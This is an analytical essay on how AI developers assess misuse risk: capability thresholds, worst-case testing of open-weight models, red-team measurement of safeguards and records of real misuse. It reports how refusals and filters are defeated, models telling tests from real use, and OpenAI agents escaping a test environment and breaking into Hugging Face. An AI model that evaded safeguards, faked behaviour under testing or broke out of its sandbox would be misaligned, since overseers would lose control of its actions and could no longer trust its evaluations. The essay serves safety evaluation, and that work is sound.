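A capability threshold is the level at which a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with the tools they already have. The developer can rely on the inability argument while the model is below the threshold, but needs safeguards once the model is above it.

OpenAI has two such levels. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model can qualify as Critical in either of two ways:

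- it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, would reach Critical. OpenAI therefore tightened security before it had finished testing, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements.

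Less than four weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had reached Critical. Astra scored perfectly on a benchmark for developing attacks from known flaws. Because some of those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built another benchmark from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two other, previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also turned unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system into working attacks.

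OpenAI notes that Astra's benchmark results come from a version meant for defensive security work, which has fewer restrictions than the default product. An ordinary customer would get less from Astra, but the threshold concerns what the model can do. OpenAI still judged the safeguards good enough for release.

### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, part of a set of notes on Anthropic's system cards (the test reports it publishes with its models), defines CB-1. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and more capable attackers. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as having reached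 CB-1 but not CB-2, and later deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections.

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to be about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model must now be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, although its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an updated threshold.

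The new version sounds harder to reach. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which the old wording might well have covered.

These decisions depend increasingly on judgement. According to *Section 2* of the same notes, Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had reached the top of many of the concrete tests, and Anthropic now puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds. When MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, examined the decision that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, the newest automated test it knew of for that threshold dated from May.

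For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams use the model in two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In the first scenario 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and in the second 14 of 16 said so. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

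The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with this decision but complains that nobody knows what numbers would have led to the opposite decision. Khlaaf and Myers West made a similar complaint about safety claims without numerical limits. A developer that doesn't set the number in advance can always decide afterwards that the result was not high enough.

### Models with published weights

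Developers have the least room for error when they publish a model's weights, because they can no longer take the model offline if an unforeseen attack appears, which is the emergency measure Goemans and colleagues rely on. A safety case for such a model therefore has to anticipate more attacks.

OpenAI had to measure what a determined attacker could obtain from gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company accepts that a rigorous assessment has to cover the changes a malicious party could feasibly make. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) examined how dangerous the model could become in biology and hacking if a capable attacker altered it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars who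 could not build a comparable model from scratch.

Overall, the altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High in both fields. On one set of written biology questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts. Testing only the released version would have missed this ability. The altered version was still much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

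Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. They concluded that it might add a little, but not much, to the help with biology already freely available. They didn't test how far an attacker could improve the other models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Zhang's account of the same study is less reassuring. On tests of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model, and the best models came within five points of the estimate for human experts. These figures are compatible with OpenAI's conclusion, because a new model may add little when the available ones are already close to expert level.

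The result also depends on the attacker Wallace and colleagues imagined. Zhang wants developers to use his taxonomy of attackers to write down such assumptions before they test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a trial. One precedent is RAND's work on the theft of model weights, which defines five levels of attacker. A level near the bottom describes a single proficient person with a few weeks and up to $10,000, and the top level describes one of the world's most capable cyber institutions treating the theft as a top priority.

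Several developers promise that their tests will match what real attackers can do, but Zhang points out that nobody can check this unless the developers describe those attackers. Developers of open-weight models need these descriptions most, yet he finds that major ones such as DeepSeek and MiniMax largely haven't published them. A description will also go out of date. Work that costs an attacker $1 million today may cost far less in a few years, and the weights will still be available.

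### What an upper bound is worth

The main objection to worst-case testing is that it reveals little about how much harm is likely. A tester who removes the refusals, supplies the best tools and assumes an expert attacker leaves out most of what prevents harm in practice. Real attackers usually have less skill and money, and many would rather do something easier. Shah and colleagues themselves note that most publicly known misuse involves manipulating information, such as faking images of politicians or impersonating people in scam calls. A developer who considered only the worst case might withhold a useful model from many people to guard against an attacker who doesn't exist.

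Supporters reply that they want an upper bound on the help an attacker could get. If a skilled attacker facing no safeguards still couldn't get enough help, the developer doesn't have to guess how many attackers there are or how well the filters work. Avoiding these guesses is an advantage because they are very uncertain for catastrophes that have never happened.

But total harm can exceed the most that one attacker could do. Goemans and colleagues admit that their template measures only whether AI makes attackers more skilled, and that AI might also let them carry out more or larger attacks. A model that raised nobody above the level of an ordinary fraudster could still do a lot of damage if a million fraudsters used it.

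The bound is also much more useful when it is low. A low result can be enough to show that a particular kind of attack is not a concern, at least for a while, but after a high result the developer needs another argument for releasing the model. OpenAI's tests of Astra showed that misuse of the model could do serious damage, but not how likely that was, so OpenAI had to rely on its safeguards to justify the release.

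## The view that evaluations should test the deployed system with its safeguards

Someone who signs up for an AI company's chatbot intending to do harm faces several safeguards. The company has trained the model to refuse some requests, filters check the user's messages and the model's replies, and staff may ban the account or report its owner to the police. Supporters of system testing want evaluators to find out how much help this person could still get. Once a model is too capable for the inability argument to apply, the case for releasing it depends on the answer.

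In its comments on draft US guidance, the American digital-rights group CDT (2024) therefore asked for red teams to work in realistic deployment environments. It also warned that a developer's guardrails may not carry over to products other companies build on its model, such as a bank's chatbot with its own filters.

### What an attacker has to get past

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, covers five practices that developers rely on, though the evidence for them is uneven. Two change the model, by filtering its training data and by training it afterwards to behave safely. Two others, monitoring and access control, protect the product. The fifth is evaluation before release, which helps the developer decide whether to release the model, on what conditions and with which safeguards.

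Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on models they trained from scratch. According to O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, the filtered models did little better than chance on questions about biological risks, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer. The researchers then tested whether someone with the weights could restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of documents on the subject. The models' scores improved but stayed well below those of the unfiltered models. Filtering may therefore be one of the few safeguards that still work after a developer publishes the weights.

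The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body, gives some reasons for caution about removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Knowledge of pathogens helps people develop vaccines as well as weapons, so a model trained without any of it would be much less useful. A model may also work out something dangerous from harmless material. Some researchers have instead tried to remove particular knowledge after training, but the Forum warns that modest effort may be enough to restore it.

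Refusals are easier to add, and attackers have often defeated them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) cites 2024 tests in which the US and British governments' AI institutes found existing models highly vulnerable, though those models are now old. The second International AI Safety Report (2026) describes many safeguards as improving but current risk management as still fallible. It also concludes that it is "unclear" whether current safeguards will work well enough for more capable systems (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*, 2026).

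In monitoring, a second, smaller model usually reads each request and answer, blocks anything that looks harmful and keeps a record. Clymer and colleagues point to an experiment in which people spent thousands of hours attacking such filters, and note that experts were very good at finding new ways past them. Evidence on access control is harder to get, because testers can measure how long it takes to open a new account after a ban but can't lawfully try everything a criminal would. The developer has to ask experts to guess the rest.

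Most products combine several of these safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), OpenAI released GPT-5 with refusal training, real-time filters, account penalties, and identifiers that help it trace API users. The institute complains that companies' policies are vague about how well such safeguards have to work. At the time, Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models called for layered defences, red teaming and monitoring, but the institute found no measurable protocols in it.

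One of the better reasons to test the whole system is that testing each safeguard separately doesn't show how well they work together. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing safeguards both individually, which makes it easier to find the faulty one, and together, which can reveal weaknesses that none of them has alone. Suppose that each of three layers stops 90% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, one request in 1,000 gets through. But if every request that gets past the first layer also gets past the other two, one in 10 gets through. Separate tests of the layers would give the same scores in both cases.

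### Testing with and without the safeguards

If a product gives no help with a weapon only because the model is ignorant, the developer's next model may know more. In March 2025, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argued that companies should therefore test a version that doesn't refuse as well as the version they sell, and report both results. They describe four possible outcomes:

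| | The product reliably refuses | The product often complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **No dangerous capability found** | Probably safe to release, even with published weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous capability found** | May be safe behind the company's own interface, but not with published weights | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

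If a company reports only that its product refuses harmful requests, readers can't know how bad a theft of the weights would be. If it reports only that the model has a dangerous capability, readers know that publishing the weights would be unsafe, but they can't judge whether to allow a restricted release.

Bowen and colleagues also found that companies rarely published results both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered dangerous capabilities only in the version with safeguards, which Bowen and colleagues considered trivial for customers to remove using a service Google sold. For Claude 3 and 3.5, Anthropic reported dangerous capabilities only for a "low-refusal" version, and didn't say how often it refused. Meta wrote a single sentence about weapons for Llama 3.1, and didn't make clear which version it had tested. Its hacking tests supposedly used models "without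 guardrails", but those models still refused some requests, which would make them look less capable than they were. OpenAI's report on o1 came closest to what Bowen and colleagues wanted, with figures for both versions. DeepSeek published no safety tests for its V3 model.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a more recent before-and-after comparison. In the first study, 527 people without expert knowledge drew up plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and 67 experts assessed the plans. The researchers set the thresholds for worrying results before collecting any data, so nobody could change them afterwards. The developer then trained the model on examples targeting the kinds of help the study had uncovered, and updated its content filter. In a follow-up test, the model no longer exceeded the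 thresholds.

This is stronger evidence than a refusal rate alone, but the second test used the same framework as the first, after the developer had repaired the weaknesses that the first test found. An attacker may want a kind of help that the tests didn't cover. Testing on new tasks that the developer hadn't seen when it made the repairs would have been more convincing.

Bowen and colleagues treat the result without safeguards as an approximation of the worst case, and the result with safeguards as a lower bound on the possible harm, since testers can't find every way of defeating the safeguards. The actual harm is somewhere between the two. This range is very wide for a capable model with good refusals, and where the actual harm falls within it depends on how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards and how many people will make that effort.

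### The five steps of the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, sets out how a developer might gather and judge such evidence. The institute is a government body that tests leading models before and after release. It recommends five steps:

1. The developer states what its safeguards have to achieve. If its rules forbid malicious cyberattacks, for instance, the requirement is that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. The developer should also say which threat actors it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
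2. It lists its safeguards. System safeguards stop people who can already use the product from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep threat actors from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time.
3. It documents evidence that they are sufficient, such as the results of red teaming, of standard sets of prompts and of automated attacks. Outsiders should gather some of this evidence or check what the developer has gathered.
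4. It plans regular reassessments, because people will find new ways to defeat the safeguards after release.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements, and will go on doing so. It should share this reasoning with outsiders who can criticise it, and might publish a redacted version.

The AI Security Institute leaves the theft of models out of these principles. It also doesn't say how much evidence is enough. No product could meet a requirement that safeguards "prevent" all cyberattacks, since some attackers will get through, so a developer needs to decide how many successful attacks it can accept. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published a few months later, addresses what testers should measure and where they should set the limit for a given level of risk. It presents the work of Clymer and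 colleagues, which several of the institute's staff co-wrote, as one possible answer.

### Measuring the effort

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, and who wants to show that the deployed assistant does not raise expected harm above some threshold. The threat actor has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an "attempt" means more than two weeks of work towards a large-scale attack.

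Experts write a set of harmful requests that such a novice might make. A red team then tries to get the protected assistant to answer them, and the developer records how much time each tester spends defeating the safeguards and how many requests succeed. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer from a version without refusals. For each tester, the developer plots a curve of successful requests against time.

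The developer wants any error in these curves to make the safeguards look weaker than they are, so it gives the red team several advantages. Red teamers may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker would have to make requests in the order their plan required. They also have at least as much money and knowledge of the safeguards as an attacker would. The developer pays them a bonus for success, drops those who do much worse than their colleagues, and hires nobody who owns shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer not to find weaknesses.

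Account bans need a separate test, because a red team that kept losing its accounts would have little time to look for other weaknesses. In the main test, the developer tells red team members when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty instead of banning them. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to regain access after real bans.

### From effort to risk

The developer now knows roughly how long it takes to defeat the safeguards, but not whether this would put anyone off. Clymer and colleagues answer that with what they call an uplift model, which has seven inputs:

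| Input | What it means | Where the number comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | Attempts per year | Expert judgement |
| *D* | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| *T* | How long people persist before giving up | Expert judgement |
| *p*(none) | Chance of success after a given time, without the assistant | Expert judgement |
| *p*(pre) | The same chance, with an assistant that never refuses | Expert judgement, using capability evaluations |
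| *Q* | Harmful requests a novice makes per day when nothing is refused | Expert judgement, using capability evaluations |
| *E* | Time needed to defeat the safeguards for a given number of requests | Red-team measurements, adjusted for bans and extrapolated |

The yearly risk is *a* × *D* × *P*, where *P* is the chance of success averaged over how long different people persist. The developer calculates this risk for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the risk the product adds.

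The model estimates a novice's chance of success with safeguards by taking the chance without them and delaying it by the time needed to defeat the safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice needs 100 answers and could get five a day from an assistant that never refuses, and so would have them all after 20 days. If the red team needed 40 days to defeat the safeguards for that many requests, then in the model a novice reaches the same chance of success after 60 days instead. A novice who would have given up after a month no longer reaches it. If defeating the safeguards takes more time than the assistant saves, the novice would be faster working without it.

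The model treats safeguards as adding time to an attempt at misuse, which seems more accurate than treating them as either working or failing. But only *E* comes from a test of the safeguards, and even *E* requires some extrapolation. The developer can't observe how many people try to cause a pandemic each year, or how long they would keep trying, because such large attacks are so rare.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs. They say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose assumptions that exaggerate the risk. For example, it assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and that an assistant affects the risk only by saving people time. They think an uncertain model is usually better than none. But if the developer is too cautious with every input, the model will raise false alarms, and the developer will hold back products that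 would have done little harm.

### A thousand attempts

A simpler calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much can depend on one of these unknowns. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year at some serious crime. Without the AI system, 0.1% succeed, or one a year. If the system had no safeguards and everyone used it, 0.3% would succeed, or three a year.

Now suppose that, with safeguards, 10% of these people still get the system's help. The 900 without help succeed at the old rate, which gives 0.9 successes a year, and the 100 with help add 0.3. The total is 1.2, so the safeguards remove nine-tenths of the added risk. If half of the people still get help, the total is 0.5 plus 1.5, or 2 a year. A government willing to accept 1.5 successes a year would allow the first product and forbid the second. The total reaches that limit when a quarter of attackers still get help.

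The capability evaluation would be identical for both products. The deciding factor is the share of real attackers who get past the safeguards, and a tester can't infer this from the share of harmful requests that get through. Suppose 10% of harmful requests get through. An attacker who needs a single answer and can make 20 independent tries has an 88% chance of getting it. An attacker who needs ten different answers, and gets one independent try at each before the company closes the account, has a one in ten billion chance of getting them all. The same score could therefore mean that most attackers get help or that practically none do, depending on what they need and how long they can keep trying.

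A red team gives better information because its members keep trying after an attempt fails, but they are not a representative sample of attackers. If five of 50 professional testers defeat the safeguards, the share of novices who can do so might be much lower, or much higher if one of the five publishes a method that others can copy.

The number of attempts may change too. If the product attracted another 1,000 people who would never have tried without it, there would be 2.4 successes a year even if the safeguards still left only 10% of attackers with help. Successful crimes would more than double, and the red team's results would not show the increase.

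### Attackers who keep learning

Critics of system testing point out that a test before release lasts for weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale. Attackers also far outnumber testers. Some people who defeat safeguards mean no harm but share their methods, and novices can then use methods they would not have discovered themselves.

Clymer and colleagues agree, so they want the developer to keep testing after release. Its red team would search the internet for new methods and even buy them from criminals, as an attacker might. The developer would reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and update the model and its filters every 24 hours to fix known ones. If the estimated risk were on course to exceed the threshold, the developer would have a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

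Clymer and colleagues simulate what would happen if someone released a method that completely defeated the safeguards. Novices would need time to use it, and in the simulation three months pass before the risk crosses the threshold, so a response within a month would be quick enough. But the three months come from example settings, not data about a real attack, and they warn that their approach is hard to justify where a few requests or a few days are enough to do great harm.

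This approach is better suited to biology than to hacking. A person who wants to grow a virus has weeks of laboratory work ahead, during which the company can notice and respond. A model like Mythos might finish a cyberattack before anyone has read the logs, so the safeguards against such attacks have to work the first time.

The example safety case must also include the claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues supported this claim partly by arguing that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. The 2026 International AI Safety Report says that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

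### Safeguards that change after the test

Developers often change their safeguards. They may tighten a filter after an incident, or loosen it because biologists complain that it blocks their work. A test result from March may therefore no longer apply to the product in June. Clymer and colleagues address this with a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place or improve, but their main evidence for it is the developer's own commitment to keep them.

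A test can also miss a gap that exists when the test is run. During the months when Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors, a red team testing the public product could have correctly reported that the filters worked. To find the gap, someone would have needed to check which traffic the filters covered.

Open-weight models largely lack the protections that a company adds at the point of use, as Zhang notes. Testing the deployed system may therefore differ little from testing the bare model, apart from any protection that data filtering gives. This means relying more on other defences, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) stresses that society needs its own measures against biological misuse alongside the technical ones.

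### Outsiders without access

Most of the evidence about safeguards comes from companies that want to sell the product. Bowen and colleagues reviewed outside testing in early 2025 and found that independent evaluators and government institutes mostly had access only to the finished version of a model, so they couldn't compare it with one that didn't refuse. Access has since improved somewhat. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists recent cases in which developers gave outside testers versions without refusals. But these testers still usually queried the model from outside the company and couldn't inspect the systems around it.

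The British government cannot insist on more either. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in AI regulation, including a "lack of statutory powers for model access" and a gap in the independent verification of safety claims.

Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators work inside the company, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as the employees who assess its risks. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The evaluators would work there continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company could remove sensitive information from a report but not criticism, and would have to give a reason for refusing any request for access. Serious problems that the company failed to fix would go to its board or another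 oversight body.

There have been two trials. In March 2026 a member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. They had less access and couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

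The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such evaluators. Companies may worry that visitors will see trade secrets or uncover something embarrassing, and Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, vetting and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor.

However, the proposal is mainly about how companies use AI internally, and both trials concerned the companies' own agents, not misuse by customers. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to cover more areas later. Extending them to misuse seems natural, since an evaluator with an employee's access could check which traffic the filters cover, how often staff act on a warning, and whether the product on sale still matches the one the red team tested. The company's records would still not show what users did with an answer outside the product.

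## The view that misuse has to be measured in actual use

Tests before release can't show how many people will try to misuse an AI system, what they will want, or how often they will succeed. Some researchers therefore want safety assessment to continue for as long as a system is in use and to draw on records of actual misuse as well as tests.

Experts have guessed wrong about misuse before. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that the Soviet Union would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. That didn't happen, but criminals did use encryption to hide what they were doing. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) gives this as an example of how routinely people misjudge threats, partly because they assume an adversary would do what they would do themselves.

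### Plausibility, performance and observed use

Goldstein, of Georgetown University, and Sastry, of OpenAI, presented their framework at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. It is meant for assessing how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given malicious purpose. Evaluators first choose the purpose, for instance by asking experts or studying past incidents, and then work through three stages:

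1. At the plausibility stage, they ask whether the system can do it at all. A red team tries to get it to succeed once. Coming close may be enough, because better tools or further training could make up the difference.
2. At the performance stage, they ask how useful the system would be to a bad actor. This depends on its quality, reliability, cost and ease of use compared with the alternatives.
3. At the observed-use stage, they ask whether people actually do it. The evidence comes from companies' monitoring, journalists, outside investigators and databases of incidents.

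People often draw conclusions from the first stage alone. In a June 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise got the attention of policymakers and journalists, but it didn't compare the chatbot with Google, so it couldn't show whether a bad actor would gain anything by using the chatbot.

At the third stage, Goldstein and Sastry want to know what people use the system for, who they are, and how often they do it. Suppose testers worry that terrorists will ask a chatbot to design a chemical weapon. The terrorists might instead use it to choose the time and place of an ordinary attack, which a chemistry test would not reveal. It also matters whether one person asked about chemical weapons once or dozens of groups ask routinely.

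### Following a fraud through the stages

In a romance scam, a fraudster pretends to be in love with someone to get their money. To check whether a model could plausibly be misused this way, a tester could ask it for affectionate messages from an invented person. The model would almost certainly write them, since honest people send such messages too.

The performance stage is harder to test. A tester could compare AI-written messages with a fraudster's usual scripts on cost, languages covered and how long strangers keep replying. Goldstein and Sastry describe a similar experiment in which researchers sent political letters to 7,132 US state legislators, who answered the AI-written ones only a few percent less often than those written by people. But nobody could ethically run a romance scam as an experiment, or give a real gang a new model to see how they use it. For phishing, Goldstein and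 Sastry suggest adding AI-written emails to the training exercises companies already run for staff.

There is now a fair amount of evidence for the third stage. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and keeping victims engaged. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), also includes romance scams among its case studies. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), offenders in that report posed as a dating agency, law firms and US officials. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) notes that the tactics were mostly old. The offenders also relied on websites and social media accounts, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that they may use different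 AI models at different points in an operation.

These cases should change what evaluators test next. It would be more useful to test how well a model can keep up a translated conversation for weeks, or produce everything a fake law firm needs, and whether the developer notices. Testing again whether it can write a love letter would add little. An evaluator who had considered only persuasive writing might find that translation helps the fraudsters more. Some tests should also combine products, since offenders do.

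Anthropic has already added tests in this way. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes people who used Claude to write software for conventional weapons. One group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and came back to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong. Alongside the report, Anthropic's red team built new evaluations of how well models can engineer conventional weapons and locate people from scraps of information.

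Observed use can also include use by potential victims. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT flags more scams than it helps carry out. Even if true, the claim doesn't show that ChatGPT reduces fraud overall, because a person who checks a suspicious message usually protects only themselves, while one fraudster may write to thousands of people.

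### What the companies have published

The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that Anthropic found its programming agent, Claude Code, carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps. It adds that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. The percentage also depends on how the steps are counted, and some steps, such as choosing the victim, matter more than most others.

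Even so, GTG-1002 is evidence that a capable attacker chose to use a commercial AI product for a real operation, which a simulation can't show. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same way of working among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also concluded that commentators were paying too much attention to AI's ability to exploit software flaws and too little to the rest of an attack, such as researching targets and sorting stolen data. If that is right, testers should give more weight to whole operations.

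The September report covers seven kinds of harm and activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. The report is therefore useful for thinking of new scenarios, but it doesn't show how common any of them are.

An earlier study comes closer to a count. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Automated safeguards and investigators had identified the accounts, and Anthropic summarised what each one had done. About 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to write malware, according to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. However, this percentage covers only the offenders Anthropic caught. If malware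 is easier to recognise than research on a victim, the percentage would be lower among offenders in general.

OpenAI's reports use other units. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's newest report, from 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence operation but doesn't disclose how many accounts were involved, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. For the Iranian operation, OpenAI counted nearly 100 articles published in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. Nobody can add up accounts, clusters and articles, or use them to tell whether misuse is growing.

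OpenAI also tries to judge how much effect an influence operation had. It rated the Russian operation that ran a fake research centre in Latin America at five, the second-highest level on its impact scale and higher than any operation in its earlier reports. Its evidence was that politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly because of the campaign. By contrast, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an elaborate fake think tank that seems to have reached few people. A test of how persuasively ChatGPT writes could hardly have predicted this difference.

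Some of what OpenAI knows about the Latin American campaign comes from reports that the operators wrote with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI couldn't corroborate all the claims in these reports, and found that the operators had asked its models to look for incidents they could take credit for. Even a complete record of what someone typed may therefore not be enough for an investigator to know what that person did.

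Outsiders have confirmed parts of some cases. OpenAI (2025) found that accounts it banned for phishing overlapped with groups that the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. In at least one case, the address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing emails. Microsoft has reported on one of the methods used by a Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's September report. These matches are good evidence that the attacks happened, but weaker evidence of how much the AI contributed, because outsiders can't read the conversations. Anthropic tries to estimate how much speed, scale and depth an attacker gained from AI, but it has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI.

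### Reading the whole account

A comment about a politician, like the phishing email in Narayanan and Kapoor's example, may look harmless on its own. Help Net Security's coverage of the February report reproduces posts by six X accounts that match a batch of comments from one ChatGPT account. Together, the matching posts are clear evidence of a coordinated campaign.

The September report describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic admits that each request seemed mundane. But the manager also used Claude to write briefings for his director that explicitly described the work as a way around European trade controls. A filter judging the requests for quotes one at a time would have had almost no evidence of that purpose, while an investigator with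 access to the whole account could read it in the manager's own words.

Weak clues can also be strong evidence when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four kinds of request are each five times as common among offenders as among other users. One such request means little, but if the four are independent, the combination is 625 times as common among offenders. In practice the clues are rarely independent. A novelist researching a poisoning might make all four requests, so someone still has to read the account.

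An investigation can also find things that a safeguard test would miss. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a virus more transmissible. A tester would have recorded a success, but Anthropic's investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform's developer was arranging for another company's model to answer whatever Claude refused. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the developer was back within days.

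However, accounts do not always correspond to individual people. One account in the September report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, and two linked Iranian units had 16 accounts between them. In another case, criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks, so their requests appeared under an innocent customer's name. Account review is also slower than a filter and may find an offender only after the harm is done.

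### What the records leave out

Careful offenders are the hardest to find. Anthropic notes that openly malicious requests are often a sign of an unsophisticated user, since a more skilled one would hide the purpose. Anthropic's records probably contain too many careless offenders and too few of the people that worst-case testers worry about. Goldstein and Sastry warn that if the hidden cases differ from the known ones, collecting more cases may not help and could even make the bias worse.

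It is also hard to know how many offenders go undetected. If a company bans 800 offending accounts in a year, there were 1,000 in total if it caught 80% of them, but 16,000 if it caught 5%. If it bans 1,600 the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have become twice as good at finding it.

In 2024 Goldstein and Sastry noted that no third party had verified that AI companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. Outsiders could check this by opening a known number of accounts, behaving like offenders, and counting how many accounts the company finds. The result would apply only to offenders who behave like the testers. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring was somewhat similar, although it concerned the company's own AI agents.

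Developers also choose which cases to publish, and may prefer those in which they caught someone. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case its report describes. It also reports failures, including a surveillance operation in which Claude complied over many sessions and nothing intervened. Including failures makes the report more believable, but readers still can't tell what it omits.

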